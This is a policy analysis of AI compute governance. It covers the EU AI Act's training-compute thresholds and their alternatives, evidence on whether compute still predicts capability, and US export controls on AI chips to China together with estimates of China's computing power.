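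Frequent changes to the threshold make planning harder for developers. A training run usually takes two to six months, so a developer could start one under one threshold and finish it under another. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding range in which they expect future thresholds to fall. They also warn that developers may time their training runs or disclosures around a predictable review schedule.

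The bigger problem is that, if McCandlish is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss most of the models that a leading developer released in 2026. Erben and colleagues made their recommendation before that information was public, and they justified it partly by saying that the models between the two thresholds included older generations that were unlikely to pose systemic risks. Some of the models in that range now appear to be new and very capable. The Commission could still designate them, but it would have to make the case for each one.

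*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, suggests using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold. The tests would help a regulator notice if models below a proposed threshold were as capable as those above it. The white paper also supports the Commission's power to change the threshold.

A threshold set in dollars would rise in compute terms without any review, because the same sum pays for a larger run as compute gets cheaper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, which used a training cost of $100 million. Such a threshold would still fall behind the frontier, where training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a dollar threshold set at the frontier would be about 1/43 of the frontier cost after three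 years, while a threshold in FLOP would be 1/125 of frontier compute. Costs are also easier to dispute than operations, since a developer that owns its chips has to decide how much of their price to charge to each run.

### Tying it to the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold is set as a fraction of the compute used by the largest existing model. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator identifies that model every three months and applies the rules to any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. They expect this to cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third of the largest run would reduce the number to 6 to 8. Epoch AI expects fewer models near the top, with only 11 above a tenth of the largest run even in 2030. A team of 36 could manage either number.

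A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run would give developers much less certainty than a fixed one, because the rules for their next model could depend on how much compute a competitor had secretly used. The largest publicly known run is Grok 4's, so the threshold today would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of three, the margin Epoch AI allows for its best estimates, the correct threshold could be from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU could use the figures that developers report to it in confidence, but publishing the threshold would then reveal how much compute the leader had used.

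The formula would also give developers a reason to manipulate it. Erben and colleagues warn that a leading laboratory could move the threshold by choosing what to disclose. For example, it could announce one very large run to raise the threshold above its own smaller models.

Basing the threshold on the long-run trend instead of the single largest model would make manipulation harder and let the regulator publish the numbers years in advance. But the trend can be wrong. If the EU's threshold had risen fivefold a year since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would now be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 would be just above it, and most of this year's Claude models would be far below.

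Any threshold that follows the frontier stops covering new models trained with only as much compute as earlier frontier models. Kumar and Manning note that this makes sense if a model is risky because it is ahead of the others, but not if the risk comes from its absolute capabilities. A law could keep a model covered once it has crossed the threshold, but that rule would not cover a new model that uses the same compute and better algorithms.

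Some proposals define the frontier by time instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading AI companies, uses a 12-month window. It acknowledges that time-based definitions also have problems and recommends that any threshold written into law be easy to change.

### Adding other criteria

The AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold, and the number of users is one of the criteria. Some harms, such as those from biased answers, become systemic only when many people use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. A criterion based on that measure would catch a popular model that took little compute to train.

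Extra criteria improve coverage the most because they can capture a dangerous model of any size or age. They also take the most work per model. A regulator can compare a reported FLOP figure with a threshold in minutes, but a designation requires evidence about what the model can do or how many people use it, and the developer can contest that evidence. Companies would also have more trouble predicting whether they were covered. User numbers don't exist until after release, so they can't replace a measure that works before training begins.

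Using these criteria only to add models would increase the workload, but combining them with a higher compute threshold could make up for some of the coverage lost by raising it. This combination is probably the best the Commission can do with its existing powers, though it depends on the Commission having enough staff to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

### The dispute over the EU's number

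The argument over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold began before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. In July 2025, when France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold, Bertuzzi reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts also supported revising it and wanted a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which involved many other interests.

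The internal Commission note that made a review of the threshold a priority for 2026 also lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis. That order is unfortunate, because the case for raising the threshold is much stronger if other criteria are ready to cover the models that a higher threshold would exclude.

In April 2026, the Commission was still uncommitted despite appeals from experts and national governments. Bertuzzi wrote that month that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months, and he described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and remain predictable.

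The threshold was still the same when enforcement began in August, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed a change since. The AI Board, where national governments discuss how to apply the Act, met on 18 November. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) lists a review of technological developments among the meeting's subjects, but no decision on the threshold.

Recent safety incidents have made enforcement a more urgent concern for campaigners. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the existing rules fully. They want the EU to be able to check what developers report about their compute, which it would need to do at any threshold.

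## Does training compute still indicate capability and risk?

Training compute is still a fairly good guide to which of two models is more capable if developers built both at about the same time and in the same way. It is a poor guide when the models were released a year or more apart, or when one reasons at length and the other answers immediately. It has always been a less accurate guide to risk than to capability.

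### The original evidence

The case for compute thresholds began with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors shrink as its developer uses more training compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, for models of a suitable size for their compute, the loss was roughly proportional to

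compute^(−0.05).

Since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%.

Regulators care about harm, which is only indirectly related to loss. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although in several cases performance improved again with still more compute. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Risk depends on what a model can do, who wants to misuse it, and how well society can defend itself. In a simple linear chain the correlations multiply, so three correlations of 0.8 would give a correlation of only about 0.5 between compute and risk.

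The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale of model capability, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its scores for the Llama 3.1 family show the effect of compute fairly cleanly, because Meta released all three sizes on the same day and trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, so compute was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 115, the 70-billion model 125 and the 405-billion model 129. About 50 times as much compute raised the score by nearly 14 points, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. This rate is approximate, because most of the gain came from the first step up in size and the smallest model's score is uncertain by several points.

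Training compute and benchmark scores are closely linked for models built by similar methods. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, as described earlier, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is only about as much as frontier training compute grows in six months.

### The same score for less compute

The link looks much weaker across several years. The scores in this table come from Epoch AI, and the compute figures are the estimates given earlier, except for Qwen's.

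| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | About 6 × 10²³, pre-training only | 145 |
| Seven Claude models | February–July 2026 | Probably below 10²⁶ for most | 152–162 |

The first three rows fit the idea that more compute means more capability, but the last two do not. Alibaba's Qwen model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. If it trained on 36 trillion tokens, as an earlier Qwen model did, its pre-training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. It would have needed more than 550 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba may have used more data, and later training could add substantially to the total. Still, the model came within 2 points of Grok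 4 nine months later, and its pre-training apparently used several hundred times less compute than Grok 4 used in total.

The Claude row relies on a statement by Sam McCandlish, who did not specify which models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But any of the seven that were below that threshold scored at least 5 points higher than Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute.

Better algorithms explain some of the gap between Qwen and Grok 4. The estimates of algorithmic progress cited earlier, 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, mainly cover pre-training. Even at the top of that range, nine months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 3.5, which is too little to explain the whole gap. Either Grok 4 used its compute poorly, or the newer Qwen model gained from methods that these estimates largely leave out.

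Distillation can make training compute understate a small model's capability, because the total excludes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. Developers who follow the leaders can also reuse published methods instead of paying to discover them. Both effects make it cheaper to match an existing model than to build the first one at that level.

The price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that smaller models keep reaching levels of performance that once required large ones. Cheaper chips and price competition also contribute, so the range is not an estimate of training efficiency.

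### When models compute for longer before answering

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out long chains of intermediate steps, so each answer takes more compute to produce. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133 on the ECI, and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it, scored 140. One estimate puts the later training at 20% of R1's total compute, which would make that total only 1.25 times V3's. At the Llama rate of 8 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that would have added less than 1 point, but the actual gain was 6.6. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, both the same size, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The reasoning version scored 145 and the other 139. At the Llama rate, a gain that large would take about five times as much training compute.

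Neither pair separates the effect of reinforcement learning, which adds to a model's training compute, from that of longer answers, which don't.

Reasoning models also sped up progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models. It fitted one straight line to the ten non-reasoning models that held the record when they came out, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to thirteen reasoning models. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Progress may since have sped up again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, while the reasoning line predicted 168 for that date.

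If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year and each tenfold increase added 8 points, compute would contribute about 5.6 points a year, less than half of the current 14. That would also explain nearly all of the old rate, even though algorithms were improving then too. The true effect of a tenfold increase in compute at the frontier is therefore probably smaller than 8 points.

The comparison between 14 and 6 has several weaknesses as evidence about compute. It tracks scores over time and doesn't include the models' training compute. Epoch AI also points out that longer answers, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute at inference all arrived within a few months, so the trend can't separate their effects. In the same analysis, three capability measures showed an acceleration, but a fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed none.

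The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put it in April 2024, with growth rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. If progress sped up five months before the first reasoning models came out, reasoning can't be the whole cause.

Index points are also not a natural unit like kilograms. A forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on how the test's designers model the results. It adds that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do, so several measures could show the same acceleration because they share a flaw. The jump in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores is harder to dismiss this way because it appears between closely related models on the same scale.

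### What growth in inference capacity measures

Li found that inference capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 a year, while 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. An average unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents each year.

These figures for the world's hardware show that developers could run more agents, or let each one work for longer, than the growth in FLOP/s implies. They don't show how much of that capacity anyone used, how it was split between additional users and longer reasoning, or whether any particular model became more capable.

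Prices provide some evidence that models are doing more work per task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for AI services and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by roughly half in a year. But reasoning models used so many more tokens that the price of a completed task stopped falling.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that more inference could make a model below a training compute threshold as powerful as one above it. But if regulators counted inference toward the threshold, the same model could be above it for one customer and below it for another, depending on how each used the model.

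FLOP would also be an awkward unit for such a threshold, because two jobs with equal FLOP can need quite different hardware. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that different kinds of agent need very different amounts of memory for the same number of operations. According to SemiAnalysis, long agent conversations in particular put pressure on high-bandwidth memory.

The gains from extra inference are limited. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* acknowledges that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase, because performance tends to level off until researchers find ways to keep improving it. But it also reproduces a result in which performance kept improving across a 10,000-fold increase. The limit evidently varies with the model and the task, which makes it hard to build into a rule.

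*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and an emerging British code of practice, and found in September 2026 that none of them attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out California, New York and South Korea, but their thresholds also count training operations. In the EU, a developer's duties last as long as a model with systemic risk is in use. But using far more compute to run a model does not, by itself, trigger any new duty.

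### Specialised models

General-purpose language models need a lot of compute partly because they learn about a very wide range of subjects. Specialised biological models need far less. Heim and Koessler note that researchers have published little on scaling laws for these models, so it is unclear how well compute predicts their capabilities, let alone their risks.

The lower US threshold for biological models, 10²³ operations, showed this problem within a year. By mid-2024, one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had been trained with six times that many operations, and many others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Yet these models did not appear clearly riskier than earlier ones.

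### Hooker's critique

That example comes from the best-known attack on compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), which called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, which made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. As with the OpenAI staff who helped write the case for compute governance, this affiliation is a reason to check the evidence, much of which is public.

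Hooker's first objection is that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Hooker credits cleaner data, instruction training, distillation, access to tools and other techniques that add little or no training compute. Improvements at inference alone could raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A new architecture could change the relationship again, as the transformer did for language.

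Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, and training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B has about 4% of Falcon 180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. It therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. The more recent comparisons with Grok 4 support Hooker's point better than the original examples do.

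Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given level of compute. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and often rest on fewer than a hundred models. Performance on actual tasks is less regular. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Without a way to predict abilities from compute, there is no scientific reason to prefer 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ to another threshold.

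Critics also complained that the laws didn't specify how to count FLOP for mixture-of-experts models, combinations of separately trained models, or models that pass from one developer to another. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since answered most of these questions. They don't solve the problem that risk often depends on a whole system rather than one model. An agent may combine several modest models with search and other tools, and no single model's training compute reflects what the combination can do. Measuring risk by training compute also makes two models with equal compute look equally risky, even if only one has had safety training.

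The usefulness of compute thresholds also depends on which risks governments want to address. In July 2024, no publicly known model exceeded the US threshold and only a handful exceeded the EU's. Hooker objected that governments with few technical staff were concentrating on hypothetical future models while existing ones were already causing harm through bias, disinformation and privacy leaks. Dozens of models now exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the objection about priorities still applies because many harms come from models far below that level.

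Finally, Hooker thinks a fixed threshold is unsuitable for a technology that changes so quickly. Fixed limits work for blood alcohol because human bodies change little from year to year. For AI, Hooker would instead base the threshold on a model like the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and moves as incomes do. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including compute, and examine the top 5–10%. They could rank biological models separately from general ones. As an illustration, 5–10% of the 324 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10²³ FLOP by 2025 would be 16 to 32.

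### Is a rough filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. A first filter, in their view, need only be cheap to apply and roughly accurate. If it wrongly catches a harmless model, the developer has only the small burden of registering it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as a first filter, and would not use it to decide whether a developer may go ahead with something dangerous. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

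This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch harmless models. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage, where models are tested. The answer therefore depends on new dangers appearing first in models trained with a great deal of compute.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended that assumption when GPT-4 was still a current model, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Grok 4 is an exception, because despite its record training run it only tied with OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, and GPT-5 passed it within a month. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and capability to be gradual, but reasoning models brought the sudden jump in the ECI only a few months later.

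They were more accurate about the gains from training and techniques applied after pre-training. They suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower to allow for these gains, and doubted that the gains would let a model skip several generations. The gain in the Qwen3 comparison, equivalent to five times the compute, is within that margin. The margin would not have covered the small Qwen model from 2026, which benefited from several kinds of progress at once.

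A filter that covers only the leading models can still give regulators warning of what smaller ones will soon do. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A regulator who had examined the leading closed models would have had perhaps half a year to prepare for an open one with similar skills, which is useful but not much time to change a law.

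### Other things to measure

Any replacement has to capture something that compute misses without losing too much of its convenience.

| Trigger | What it captures | When it is known | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of one model's training | Before training | Better methods, inference, specialised models |
| Effective compute | Scale, adjusted for better methods | Before training, roughly | The size of the adjustment |
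| Capability tests | What a model can do in the test | Once there is a model to test | Dangers that nobody tests for |
| Developer's spending | Total effort, including experiments | From company accounts | Which model is risky |
| Number of users | How many people a failure could affect | After release | Dangerous models with few users |

**Effective compute** multiplies a model's training compute by the improvement in algorithms since some base year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better indicator than raw compute but harder to measure. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would have an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁵ in 2024 terms. With the range of 1.8 to 5.3 for annual improvement, the result could be from about 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶. The adjustment would therefore introduce more uncertainty than most developers have about their own operation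 counts.

**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. They can show that a small model is dangerous or that a large one isn't. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the main threshold because they can't cover every risk an advanced system might pose. For reasoning models, the result also depends on how long the tester lets the model work, so a model that passes when given little time might fail when given more.

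Benchmark scores have another weakness if the law uses a fixed cutoff. Some benchmark questions leak into training data, which inflates the results. When Zhu removed benchmarks suspected of this, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated rate at which quality-adjusted prices fell changed by 0.49 log points a year, which is large relative to the headline figure of 0.73. Although Zhu was studying prices, the result suggests that leakage would affect a rule that selects the top-ranked models, as Hooker proposes, less than one that requires a particular score.

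A developer's spending includes much of what a single model's compute total leaves out, such as failed experiments, teacher models and the cost of serving customers. A rule for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on computing would probably have covered Anthropic from 2024, given how fast its spending has grown, and would still cover it even if each new model took less compute to train. But company accounts don't show which model deserves attention, and a small group working on a specialised model might never spend enough to be covered. A spending rule would also cover companies that buy a lot of computing for ordinary products, unless it counted only AI development.

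A law that combines a compute threshold with another criterion can cover fewer or more models than the threshold alone, depending on how it joins the two. California's revenue condition spares small companies, but it can't bring in any model that the compute threshold misses. The EU can extend its rules to models below its threshold by designating them.

Heim and Koessler favour combining compute with capability tests, to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers, to identify the most widely used. Compute would still serve as the initial filter. A law that also applied to developers spending above a set amount would cover the small, efficient models that large companies now produce, but it would miss a biological model from a modestly funded laboratory. Covering that model would require a rule based on what it is designed to do and the data it is trained on.

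## How do chip measurements inform export controls?

A company needs a US licence to sell China any data-centre AI chip with at least about 30% of an H100's processing speed, and some weaker chips need one too. The argument over these limits depends partly on how much computing power China already has. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A broader estimate, which includes smuggled and rented chips, puts the share China can access at about 14%.

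### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). Its definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, known as BIS. In terms of the speeds on a chip's specification sheet, the formula is

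TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

A data-centre chip is controlled if its TPP is 4,800 or more. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so a chip reaches the limit at 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful just because it is working with shorter numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

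For the H100 and for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, the 16-bit speeds give

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370.

The H100 is therefore at more than three times the main limit and the H20 at about half of it.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid, because a company could sell several small chips instead of one large one and let the buyer link them. So the rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. They control a chip with a density of 5.92 or more if its TPP is at least 1,600. For example, a 400 mm² chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6, so it needs a licence even though its TPP is half the main limit. Only silicon with modern transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

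A second set of limits covers weaker data-centre chips. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is just below 2,400. If its silicon is the same size as the H100's (814 mm²), its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the chip to fit under both limits.

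Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the controls if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. Those at or above that threshold, such as the fastest gaming cards, may qualify for a licence exception.

### From the A100 to the H20

The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them by pointing to China's military modernisation and its policy of using civilian technology for defence. The original limits covered both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and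 116,000 H800s in the year that these chips were legal.

In October 2023, BIS replaced the original limits with simpler ones, described in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new limits did not depend on connection speed, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. Nvidia then designed the H20, and China bought about 1.5 million of them. At reported prices of $10,000–13,000 each, those sales were worth $15–19 billion.

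Like the H100-equivalent, TPP leaves out memory. The H20 does arithmetic slowly but reads its memory quickly, and *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. The TPP limits therefore allowed China to buy large numbers of a chip well suited to running models, though not to training them.

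The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence, even though the chip was below every published limit. It reversed this decision three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide by issuing the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have sorted countries into tiers and limited how much AI computing power many of them could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security also used the framework to introduce controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework.

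### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the decision allowed sales of a chip with more than three times the TPP of the main limit.

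Applicants must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Sales of any chip model to China, measured in total computing power, can't exceed 50% of sales of that model to US customers. If US customers had bought two million H200s, for instance, China could buy one million, which would nearly double the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

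In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and the MI325X is at least as fast, the approved chips would increase China's 2025 stock by about three-quarters.

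Few of the AI chips that the US approved for sale to China seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records, dated 11 May, list the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

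### Chips that China rents

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. BIS then issued a rule on remote access, which Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents as a way to stop companies from getting around the existing controls. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, this limit is

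12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 30% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about 17 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is far below what a developer needs for frontier training. Only about 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s would reach the limit. Under the rule, chips in data centres that operate as a single system count together, so spreading them over several linked sites doesn't avoid the limit.

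Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Framework. It also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS considers these countries likely routes for diverting chips to China. Qualifying American companies operating in these five countries are exempt.

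As of early December 2026, BIS considers H200 sales to China case by case and presumes it will refuse licences for faster chips. The remote-access rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments on it until January and could still change it.

### A growing stock and a shrinking share

Epoch AI's estimates for China add up to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Roughly 460,000 of these came from legal imports of Nvidia and AMD chips, and 700,000 from Huawei. The total was about 244,000 at the start of 2024, so it grew almost fivefold in two years.

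China's share of the world total fell anyway, because the rest of the world added chips faster. Epoch AI's sales records put the world's stock at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and 20 million at the end of 2025, an increase of about 12.5 times. The change in China's share was therefore

4.8 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 0.38,

which means that the share fell by more than 60%, from about 15% to between 5% and 6%. The starting share was probably somewhat lower than 15%, because the early world total leaves out several chip makers.

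The Chinese total depends heavily on Huawei. If the US Commerce Department's much lower count of Huawei's 2025 output were correct, the total would be under 800,000. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that its estimate leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk tried to include both, along with the output of smaller Chinese chip makers.

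| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimates that there are about 1.8 million chips inside China and that rented chips add another 56%. Together, these make up about 14% of the world's stock. This share includes all the compute that Chinese companies can use, while Epoch AI's 5% includes only what they own. King (2026) similarly estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's compute.

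The smuggling estimate is especially fragile. For 2024 it relies on a think tank's median of 140,000 chips, within a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the American hyperscalers.

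Corvino's analysis in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second from ChinaTalk, started from the compute that China's AI models need and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk finds the match somewhat encouraging, but I don't think it should count for much, because the figure depends on an assumption about how much of its capacity China uses. Corvino found that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that the country uses only 20% of its total capacity. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million.

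### How many chips can China make?

Forecasts of China's own chip production differ even on whether it will rise or fall. IFP collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1–4% of American companies' output. For 2026, Bloomberg expected Huawei's output to rise from 95,000 to 160,000, while SemiAnalysis expected it to fall from 146,000 to 62,000.

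Memory seems to limit China's production of AI chips more than factory capacity for processors does. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers to reach 80,000 a month in 2027, nearly 80% more than at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But US controls have left China short of high-bandwidth memory. IFP calculates that China's expected memory production in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to 55,000 B300s.

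Low yields make the problem worse. According to reports cited by IFP, only 5–20% of Huawei's AI chips are usable, compared with a likely 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei has also relied on stockpiles of foreign parts. As of October 2025, every Ascend chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. IFP therefore thought China might not yet have made these chips domestically in large numbers.

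### Scenarios for the gap

IFP wrote its study when the Trump administration was considering sales of the B30A, a version of the B300 with half the performance at about half the price. With a TPP of around 30,000, the B30A would have been more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. IFP calculated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American cluster of B300s by buying twice as many B30As, for only about 20% more.

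The study projects how much computing power each country would acquire in 2026. It assumes that American companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, that China produces 167,000, and that the United States gets three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China. If China gets none of them, the American advantage is

(0.75 × 6.89 million) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31.

The other scenarios vary how many chips China buys or smuggles, and whether manufacturers can produce extra chips to meet Chinese demand or have to take them from other customers.

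| Scenario | Chips going to China, as a share of planned American output | US advantage with extra production | US advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0% | 31 times | 31 times |
| Ban, some smuggling | 4% | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 16% | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nvidia sells China 45% of its planned output | 28% | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
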